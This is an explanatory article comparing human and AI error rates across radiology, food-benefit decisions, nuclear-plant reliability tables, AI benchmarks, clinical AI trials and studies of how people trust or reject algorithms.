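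The knee figure comes from *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (Brejnebøl, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), in which two consultants, two technologists and two trainee radiologists graded 99 knees. An error here means a grade that differed from the two consultants' joint opinion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the consultants scored 0.89 with each other, and 0.96 and 0.94 with their own gradings from at least four weeks earlier. Lenskjold and colleagues add that specialists still debate whether the X-ray criteria describe the illness properly.

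*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts radiologists' error rate at 3 to 5 percent in day-to-day work, but at an average of 30 percent in studies that look back at old films. The difference comes largely from the share of films that are abnormal. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists got 33 percent of films wrong in a classic study that used only abnormal ones, but the error rate is about 4 percent in ordinary practice, where many films are normal. A radiologist who misses a third of abnormal films and never raises a false alarm is still 96 percent accurate if 12 percent of the films are abnormal.

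### When experts disagree with themselves

*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) distinguishes a discrepancy, where two readings differ, from an error, where a reading is wrong by some reference standard. Many of the numbers quoted as radiologists' error rates are discrepancy rates.

The radiologist L. H. Garland's study of 5,000 chest X-rays, published in 1959, is still a common source for human error rates. *Let us talk about mistakes* reports that the study found 30 percent disagreement between readers and 21 percent between two readings by the same person. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal scans without knowing who had first reported them. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports 26 percent of the time and with their own 32 percent of the time.

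If a radiologist gives two conflicting readings of one scan, either at least one is wrong or the scan doesn't settle the question. When the scan doesn't settle it, as with the disputed scratches on Ng's factory products, a system can match only one of the readings.

Not all disagreements between radiologists affect the patient's treatment. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants reviewed 993 emergency CT and MRI scans that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5 percent of the reports, but only 5.6 percent of all reports had a discrepancy that would change treatment, and 1.8 percent had a major one. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (2024) found a similar 14 percent in 1,250 CT scans, but classed 6 percent as major. The same work can therefore have an error rate of 2, 6 or 14 percent, depending on how serious a mistake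 has to be to count.

Error rates also depend on who reads the scan. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* (2026) examined radiologists' reports on small lung growths in 243 CT scans. Expert reviewers found a wrong or missing follow-up plan in 10 percent of the reports. The rate was 15 percent for outsourced reports, 9 percent for those by the hospital's own non-specialists and zero for those by its specialists. The specialists wrote only 46 reports, so their true error rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

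### Diagnoses and the errors nobody finds

Doctors rarely learn the true diagnosis of every patient, which makes their error rate hard to measure. Autopsies give firm answers for a small group. Brady cites a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care. In 16 cases the autopsy revealed a major condition that might have led to different treatment and a longer life if doctors had known about it. In another 10 it revealed a major condition that would probably not have changed the treatment. Patients who die in intensive care are among the sickest in the hospital, so the figures are a poor guide to how often doctors misdiagnose patients in general.

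Hospitals' own records of errors leave out the mistakes nobody notices. *Diagnostic errors in an accident and emergency department* (Guly, 2001) lists 953 errors in 934 patients over four years, almost 80 percent of them missed fractures. The list includes only mistakes that one consultant discovered or heard about. A missed fracture is likely to be found when the pain continues or someone else looks at the X-ray, but a wrong diagnosis in a patient who recovers anyway may never be found.

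Reviewing a case when the outcome is already known exaggerates errors. In a 1993 study that Brady lists, reviewers examined earlier mammograms of women who later turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome found signs of cancer on 41 percent of the mammograms, while those who knew found signs on 75 percent. A court or newspaper judging a missed cancer usually knows the outcome too.

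### Food benefits

Official statistics on administrative decisions are rare, but the United States publishes them every year for its food-benefit program, SNAP. State offices decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. States then check a sample of about 50,000 case files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of them (Fox 5 NY, 2026).

USDA (2026) put the payment error rate for SNAP, the federal food assistance program, at 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The rate was 10.93 percent in 2024, and it does not measure fraud (USDA, 2025). Congress will require states with error rates above 6 percent to pay part of the cost of benefits, and Payments Dive reported that all but 10 states exceeded that threshold.

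The 10.62 percent rate is a share of benefit money ($10.1 billion of about $95 billion), not of decisions. If every household were due the same amount, the rate would be 10 percent whether one household in ten received nothing or half of all households received 20 percent too much. The rate also doesn't separate caseworkers' mistakes from wrong information that households supplied. It measures how well the whole process works, and software that took over the caseworkers' part would still produce some of the same errors.

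### Error tables for nuclear plants

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants can't wait for operators to make enough mistakes to count, so they estimate error rates from tables. The best-known tables are in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory. The handbook came out in draft in 1980 and in its final edition in 1983.

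The analyst splits a job into small actions and looks up a nominal error probability for each. Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) gives examples from the draft. An operator picks the wrong control from a group of similar labeled ones 0.3 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time fails to notice that an item in front of them has the wrong status. When a control turns the opposite way from what people expect, an operator under stress turns it the wrong way half the time.

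The analyst then multiplies the nominal figure to allow for stress, the type of task and experience. In these multipliers, which Panko reprints, a novice is someone with less than six months in the job.

| Stress | Following steps, skilled | Following steps, novice | Diagnosing and deciding, skilled | Diagnosing and deciding, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
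| Moderately high | ×2 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |

A novice diagnosing a fault under moderately high stress would therefore pick the wrong control 3 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent. Boredom also doubles the error rate.

The next adjustment is for checking. A simplified version of the method, also by Swain, assumes that checks miss one error in ten, which would bring the novice's 3 percent back to 0.3 percent. In a later method based on the same tables, described in course materials from Idaho National Laboratory, having barely enough time multiplies the error probability by ten, and having extra time divides it by ten. It also accounts for linked errors between people, similar to two models failing on the same question. If a second person depends heavily on the first, and the first has already made a mistake, the method averages the second person's own error probability with 1. A checker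 who would normally be wrong 1 percent of the time is then wrong 50.5 percent of the time.

The same course warns against applying an error rate from one kind of task to a different kind. The tables give 0.3 to 1 percent per operation for routine repetitive work. A pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453 has to hit 3,996 critical notes. At that rate, the pianist would play 12 to 40 wrong notes per performance, too many to sustain a career.

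According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), the error rates came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical plants and expert estimates. Swain and Guttmann considered them good enough to compare plant designs and procedures, and to make rough comparisons between plants. The rates are a better guide to what makes errors more or less common than to how often any particular group of workers is wrong.

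### Where 95 percent accuracy falls

A system that is 95 percent accurate would be much worse than people at some of these jobs and much better at others, if its errors were counted the same way as theirs.

| Task | What the rate counts | Human error rate | A 95 percent accurate system would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in data | Fields | 0.14–0.29% | Far worse |
| Writing code | Lines | 1.9–3.7% | Worse |
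| Building spreadsheets | Cells | 3.9% | Slightly worse |
| Reading general X-rays | Films | 3–6% | About equal |
| Abstracting medical records | Fields | 6.57% | Slightly better |
| Setting food benefits | Dollars | 10.62% | Better |
| Judging knee osteoarthritis | Knees | 10–14% | Better |
| Reporting emergency scans overnight (trainees) | Reports with any discrepancy | 14.5% | Better |
| Extracting data from journal articles | Items | About 30% | Far better |

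Some of these comparisons are more certain than others. In typing, a system with a 5 percent error rate would make errors 17 times as often as a single typist, and counting errors differently is unlikely to close that gap. For medical records, individual studies found human error rates from 0.7 to 27.8 percent, so the system would be more accurate than some teams but not others. On the overnight scans, it would be about as accurate as the trainees if only mistakes that change a patient's treatment counted.

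Whether an AI system is accurate enough can also depend on who would otherwise do the work. If a system were right on 95 percent of follow-up plans for lung growths, it would beat the outsourced radiologists, who were right on 85 percent, and the hospital's non-specialists, who were right on 91 percent. It would probably not beat the specialists, who got all 46 of their plans right.

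## Tests of AI and people on the same cases

A human error rate from one study and a machine error rate from another can't show which is more accurate, because the cases may differ in difficulty. Radiologists get 4 percent of films wrong in ordinary practice, but they got 33 percent wrong when every film was abnormal. A machine with a 10 percent error rate would look poor beside the first figure and excellent beside the second. Researchers have to test both on the same films to find out which is more accurate.

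### What a fair comparison needs

Testing AI and people on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a machine reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and a radiologist reads 940 correctly. If they read different scans, the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy (machine minus radiologist) runs from −1 to +3 percentage points. If they read the same scans, only the scans that one read correctly and the other misread affect the difference. If there are 30 such scans and the machine is right on 20, the interval runs from about 0 to 2 points.

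A fair test gives the AI and the people the same information, time and answer format. A radiologist at work can look up a patient's earlier scans, and will probably do worse in a test without them. Answer format alone can change scores by more than most claimed leads. Kang and colleagues found that people's accuracy on the same picture questions was 16 to 21 points lower with all the original answer options (up to five) than with two.

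The right comparison group depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging how close AI is to general human ability, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A hospital considering scan-reading software would learn little from such a sample and needs to test the radiologists who would otherwise read the scans.

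Researchers also have to say how they combined people's answers. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 94 percent of the time. Either figure could be reported as "human accuracy", and a model that is right 87 percent of the time would be more accurate than each individual but less accurate than the majority vote.

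A buyer may accept a machine that is slightly worse than people if it is cheaper or faster. Medical researchers test for this with a non-inferiority trial. They first set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new method may be and still be acceptable. They set it before the trial because anyone who has seen the results can always find a margin that the machine passes. The new method passes only if the worst value in the interval for the difference is inside the margin. With a margin of half a point, the machine in the example would pass if it read the same scans as the radiologist and fail if it read different ones. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a machine is close enough to people, because a small test will usually miss even a large difference.

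Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and argues that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

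### "Superhuman" reading scores

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of tests of English-language understanding on which the models it evaluated scored nearly 20 points below people. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reported that a Microsoft model led the ranking with an average score of 90.3, against 89.8 for people.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that people and models had been scored on different sets of questions in almost all the language-understanding tasks it examined. The models answered every question, while on most tasks people answered a random 100. On one yes-or-no reading test, people scored 89 percent on 100 questions, which were 3 percent of the total, and the five best models scored between 90.5 and 92.4 percent on the full set. The 95 percent confidence interval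 for the human score runs from about 81 to 94 percent, which includes the scores of all five models.

The people tested may also have had little reason to try hard. One task paid its 2,257 online workers $3.60 an hour, and the best model beat them by almost five points. People got 18 percent of the answers wrong on another task, which was true-or-false, and nobody recorded their pay.

Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key marks as true the statement that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. In a question about what changes an object's motion, the key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass". A careful reader loses points on both questions, but a model trained on thousands of answers from the same source can learn their quirks and score points that the reader can't.

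Models can also score higher on a test when its questions or answers were in their training data. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of one question-answering model that was right 76 percent of the time on a popular test, but less than 2 percent of the time on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that either the models of the time or people performed better. Today's models are much stronger, but when a new model beats an old human score, any flaws in how that score was produced still affect the comparison.

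### Five percent error on ImageNet

The best-known human baseline in AI came mostly from one person. ImageNet's yearly contest tested software on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Each entry had five guesses per picture and got it wrong if none matched the official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of two people who took the same test. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 pictures, then labeled 1,500 more and got 5.1 percent wrong. The best software of 2014 got 6.8 percent wrong on the same 1,500 pictures. The second person practised on 100 pictures, then labeled 258 and got 12 percent wrong.

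Karpathy's error rate of 5.1 percent became known as "human-level performance". In 2015 a Microsoft team reported a system with an error rate of 4.94 percent, which they described as the first to surpass it. The lead was only 0.16 points, but the 95 percent interval for Karpathy's score alone is about 4.0 to 6.3 percent. The team warned that the result did not mean that machines were better than people at recognizing objects in general.

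About a quarter of Karpathy's mistakes happened because he didn't know or remember that the right category was on the list, and over a third came from failing to make fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog. A person who had spent months with the categories would have made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful test for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Over a year, five trained people relabeled 40,000 pictures, allowing more than one right answer where a picture showed several things, and then took the test themselves. Only the newest models matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people still scored 4 points higher than the best model. On a newer set of pictures gathered in the same way, the people did as well as before and every model did worse, which suggests that the models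 had adapted to the original set.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Someone who named every picture correctly in one guess would therefore score at most about 94 percent. For *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that some leading models made on ImageNet and judged that nearly half were not mistakes.

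### Human parity in speech

Switchboard, the usual test for transcribing conversation, consists of recorded phone calls between strangers on set topics. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft sent the test calls through the company's usual transcription service, in which one professional typed a transcript and a second listened again and corrected it. The professionals had a word error rate of 5.9 percent, and Microsoft's software had 5.8 percent. On a second set of calls, between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3 and 11.0 percent. The paper's claim of parity is therefore based on a comparison with one transcription service on two sets of old phone calls.

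A few months later, researchers at IBM had three professionals transcribe the same calls and a fourth check the work. They reported the best of the three, whose error rate was 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on the calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had an error rate 0.7 points higher on Switchboard and 4.2 points higher on the other calls. Microsoft reached 5.1 percent on Switchboard later in 2017. The IBM team also noted that most of the speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training recordings, so the software had already learned from their voices.

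The comparison can also hold AI to too high a standard. The columnist Kalev Leetaru complained that people often judge live speech recognition against captions that several human transcribers produced offline and checked repeatedly, when the alternative is a person typing in real time. For captioning a live broadcast, the right baseline is the live typist's error rate.

Neither test is much use for ranking systems today. By 2022 the best models' first guess matched the official label on 91 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures, which leaves little room for improvement if 6 percent of the labels are wrong. For speech, the harder question is how well software transcribes recordings unlike the test calls. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five companies' systems on interviews and found average word error rates of 35 percent for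 Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Koenecke and other colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of audio clips. Such inventions barely change an average word error rate, but they could mislead a doctor who relied on the transcript.

### Professional work

Most office work has no answer key, so OpenAI had experts judge it. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who averaged 14 years' experience. The tasks, which included legal briefs, slide decks and spreadsheets, take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, another expert in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour.

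The best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons with professionals. This figure makes the model look closer to a professional's level than it was, because it counts every tie in the model's favor. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie more than half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so readers have to check which figure a headline uses. Two expert graders who judged the same comparison agreed 71 percent of the time.

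Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a later result from December 2025, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of the time. That is 23 points higher than the best score in the original paper, published two months earlier, and several newer models have come out since. Better presentation may explain part of any gain. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting, and instructing it to check its layouts raised its win rate by 5 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 percent of the time with slides and 14 percent with plain text.

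A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. The researchers asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3 percent were catastrophic, meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. GPT-5 failed to win about 61 percent of the comparisons, so roughly 2 of every 100 tasks produced work rated catastrophic. The researchers did not rate the professionals' work in this way, so the results don't show whether people make such serious errors more or less often.

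The paper includes enough figures on cost to apply the break-even reasoning to whole tasks. A professional's work on an average task costs $361, and an expert's review of the model's version costs $86. GPT-5 itself costs less than a dollar. Suppose an expert reviews the model's work, uses it if it is better than a professional's, and otherwise does the task from scratch. With a 39 percent win rate, the average cost is

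$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

which is $54 less than having the professional do everything. The model has to win about 24 percent of the time to cover the cost of the review. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent, so trying it first would have cost more than ignoring it.

If nobody reviewed the work, GPT-5 would save about $360 a task. Its catastrophic mistakes alone would cancel that saving if each cost about $20,000 more than the professionals' own mistakes cost. The tasks were also easier than real ones in one respect, because each came with complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

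Averages can hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own staff use AI agents for research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents, working without human help, finished an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Their estimated success rate on all tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35 percent, up from 13 percent.

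These figures show how much the agents can do unaided, but they don't compare the agents with people. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task, but didn't measure how often a person given that much time would succeed. A 25 percent success rate may still be useful if failures are obvious and do little harm, though running the agents can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' computing bills at up to $23,000 a day.

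### Two errors in 25 questions

Medicine has the longest record of tests comparing AI with professionals. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, searched almost 42,000 records and found nine studies that compared modern AI with doctors on the same task. They concluded that AI performed about as well as experienced clinicians and better than inexperienced ones. The comparison groups ranged from two people, a neuroradiologist and an image analyst, to 145 dermatologists, and some tests used 100 images or fewer.

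Small tests are still common. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) tested AI on aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Nine specialist doctors, ChatGPT-5.2 and a group of three other models that decided by majority vote answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT-5.2 got 24 right (96 percent) and the group of models got 23 (92 percent). The heart surgeons averaged 96 percent, the radiologists 92 and the emergency doctors 89.

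A system that makes two errors in 25 cases has an observed error rate of 8 percent, but the 95 percent interval for its true rate runs from 1 to 26 percent. A system with a true rate of 26 percent would make two errors or fewer in 2.5 percent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 1 percent would make two or more about equally often. Even a system that gets 24 of 25 cases right could have a true error rate of 20 percent.

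Ekingen and Ucdal set an equivalence margin of 10 points either way in advance. They report that the group of models was equivalent to the radiologists, with a 90 percent interval for the difference of 8.4 points in each direction. The standard formula for two separate sets of answers gives about 10.3 points, which is outside the margin. They also calculate that their study had only a 15 to 25 percent chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. Their advice to treat the lack of a significant difference as inconclusive is sounder than their claim of equivalence.

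The results also call for caution because the questions came from freely available exam material, which the models may have seen in training. The paper dates its AI tests to January 2025, but OpenAI released one of the models it tested, GPT-5.2, about eleven months later. The paper also reports that the three voting models were right on all 21 questions where they agreed, and suggests using their agreement as a sign of confidence. But its error analysis describes all three giving the same wrong answer about a patient who also had a stroke, so at least one unanimous answer would have been wrong. ChatGPT-5.2 made the same mistake, as did two of the emergency doctors.

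### A trial with 106,000 women

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, shows what is needed to establish non-inferiority when the stakes are high. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

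Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false positives. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. The results, published in 2023 and 2025, looked excellent but didn't settle whether the AI was safe. Finding more cancers is not always better, because screening can find slow-growing tumors that would never have harmed anyone. A reader who finds more cancers might also still miss some dangerous ones.

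The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew quickly afterwards. The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 20 percent, so the AI method would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard screening.

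The final results came out in *The Lancet* in early 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper end was below 1.2, though only narrowly. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes values above 1. Even with 106,000 women, the trial had only 175 interval cancers to compare, and 25 exam questions provide far less evidence about rare and serious mistakes.

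Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Of the other 65, some were probably cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, some may never have caused harm, and some may be due to chance. Longer follow-up could help to tell these apart. In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so it doesn't show how well the software would do alone. It also tested only one product in one country, and approval rules for devices have to address whether such a result carries over to other products and hospitals.

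### When people use the machine's answer

Most AI in hospitals advises a doctor, so what matters to patients is how accurate the doctor and the software are together. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear doctors diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI diagnosis beside each picture. The software alone got the main diagnosis right for 95 of the 100 photographs.

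| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Senior trainees (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior trainees (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

Over the 1,300 assessments (13 doctors times 100 pictures), 384 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 46 went from right to wrong. In 33 of those 46, the software's diagnosis had matched the doctor's original, correct one, so the doctor changed it for some reason other than the AI's advice, much as radiologists contradict their own earlier readings of a scan. Only the other 13 changed after the software's diagnosis had differed from the doctor's.

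Every group did much better with the AI than without it, but none matched the software alone. The doctors made 129 errors in their final answers, and would have made 65 if they had copied the software every time. They rejected its diagnosis 104 times, and their final answer was right in only 33 of those cases. When the professors rejected it, they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the junior trainees.

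The answer key probably favored the software. Two specialists labeled the photographs, and the researchers discarded any picture on which the two disagreed. The AI had trained on thousands of other pictures labeled and filtered the same way, so, as with Ng's factory products, some of its lead may come from predicting the labelers' habits. The discarded pictures were presumably harder, and the researchers didn't record how many there were. The test also included no healthy ears, which make up a large share of what doctors see. Every doctor worked alone first and with AI second, so some of the improvement could come from three months of extra experience, especially among the trainees.

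The 13 harmful changes may be examples of automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In one, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor changes a correct diagnosis to match the software. In the other, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist skims a scan that the software has cleared. A study in which the software always gives an explicit diagnosis can measure only the first kind.

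In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether wrong suggestions attributed to an AI mislead radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

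The size of the effect depends on how often the software is wrong. Using the least experienced group's figures, doctors with software that is right 95 percent of the time would be right in 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 percent of cases. With software that is right 70 percent of the time, they would be right in 62 percent. A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time alone would do better with the first and worse with the second. The calculation assumes that doctors would trust both equally, though those who often saw the weaker software fail might start to ignore it.

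Ear doctors who kept their own wrong answers trusted the software too little, and this lost far more correct diagnoses than automation bias did. A doctor and the software together can be more accurate than either alone only if the doctor can tell the software's good answers from its bad ones. The ear study gave the doctors little help with this. The software showed a diagnosis without indicating how likely it was to be right, and the median doctor spent three seconds on a picture.

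*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

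Combining people and AI reduced performance mainly on tasks that involved choosing between options, and tended to improve it when they created something together, such as a piece of text. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and today's models are better than people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human review probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks than it did then. These are average results, though, and they don't show whether review is worthwhile in a particular case. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worthwhile if they catch the rare disastrous error.

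Some researchers think developers should test people and AI together from the start. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, propose "centaur" evaluations, in which people and AI solve tasks together, and argue that these would push developers toward tools that help people instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, likewise criticize the focus on superhuman performance by AI working alone. Their case is strongest where a person will stay in charge anyway, because neither the software's score nor the doctor's predicts how they will do together.

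How the work is divided also matters. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision on every case. In the MASAI trial, the software's score determined which cases needed a second radiologist, which reduced the number of readings by 44 percent without a significant change in interval cancers. Very few of the pooled experiments tested that kind of division.

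## Experiments on trust after a machine makes a mistake

When the ear doctors rejected the software's diagnosis, they were right only about a third of the time. Psychologists have puzzled over this kind of refusal for decades. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared how well people and simple formulas forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and reported that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior and found that formulas were 10 percent more accurate than people on average, but many experts went on trusting their own judgment.

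Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in machines faster than in each other after seeing them err. A driver who picks a slow route will usually shrug it off, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same mistake. If they are right, watching a machine forecast will put people off it even when it is more accurate than a person, because every forecaster is sometimes wrong.

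### One bet, four groups

In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They had to predict real former business students' percentile ranks among their classmates from details such as test scores and interview quality. The researchers had also built a statistical model that used the same details to make forecasts.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Before forecasting results for ten more students, all participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay, which was $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

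In Studies 3a and 3b, the bet moved online and the task changed to ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. Participants bet on a single forecast worth up to $1. *An example data analysis* later reran part of the Study 1 analysis from the raw data, and *Reproducing the original findings* did the same for Study 3b. Both match the published numbers and list how many people bet on the model.

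| What participants saw first | Study 1 (students): bet on the model | Study 3b (air passengers): bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

The share of people who bet on the model was 40 percentage points lower in Study 1, and 14 points lower in Study 3b, among those who had seen its forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong made little difference to people's choices, although their errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on the student task and 90 to 97 percent larger on the passenger task.

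Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were among the least likely to bet on the model. Even the 610 were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in Study 3a that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These results count against the hope that measuring human error will settle the argument. People who saw only the model's forecasts were like the managers at Elmore's conference, who knew the machine's error rate but had no human error rate to compare it with. People who also saw their own forecasts could make that comparison, yet they bet on the model no more often.

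Two of the other studies tested whether the result depended on details of the bet. In Study 2 all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers paid them under three rules. Most still avoided the model, especially under the rule that paid for any forecast within 20 points, which made people more confident in their own forecasts. In Study 4 participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model err still made participants less willing to bet on it, but they were more willing to bet on it over a stranger than people in Study 1 had been to bet on it over themselves.

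### Confidence, and how bad the model looked

The researchers also asked people how confident they were in each forecaster, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it a little over 3, and those who had seen them rated it about 2.5. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. Seeing the model's errors had therefore lowered confidence in it to roughly the level of people's confidence in themselves. But three quarters of the people who had seen those errors bet on themselves, and people who were equally confident in both forecasters usually chose the human. It seems that people had to think the model was clearly better before they would bet on it.

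People also greatly overestimated both the model and themselves. In Study 3b, those with no practice thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get about 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2. After seeing both at work, people lowered their estimates to about 16 for the model and 9 for themselves. On average they still expected the model to be exactly right nearly twice as often as they would be, but 58 percent of them bet on themselves.

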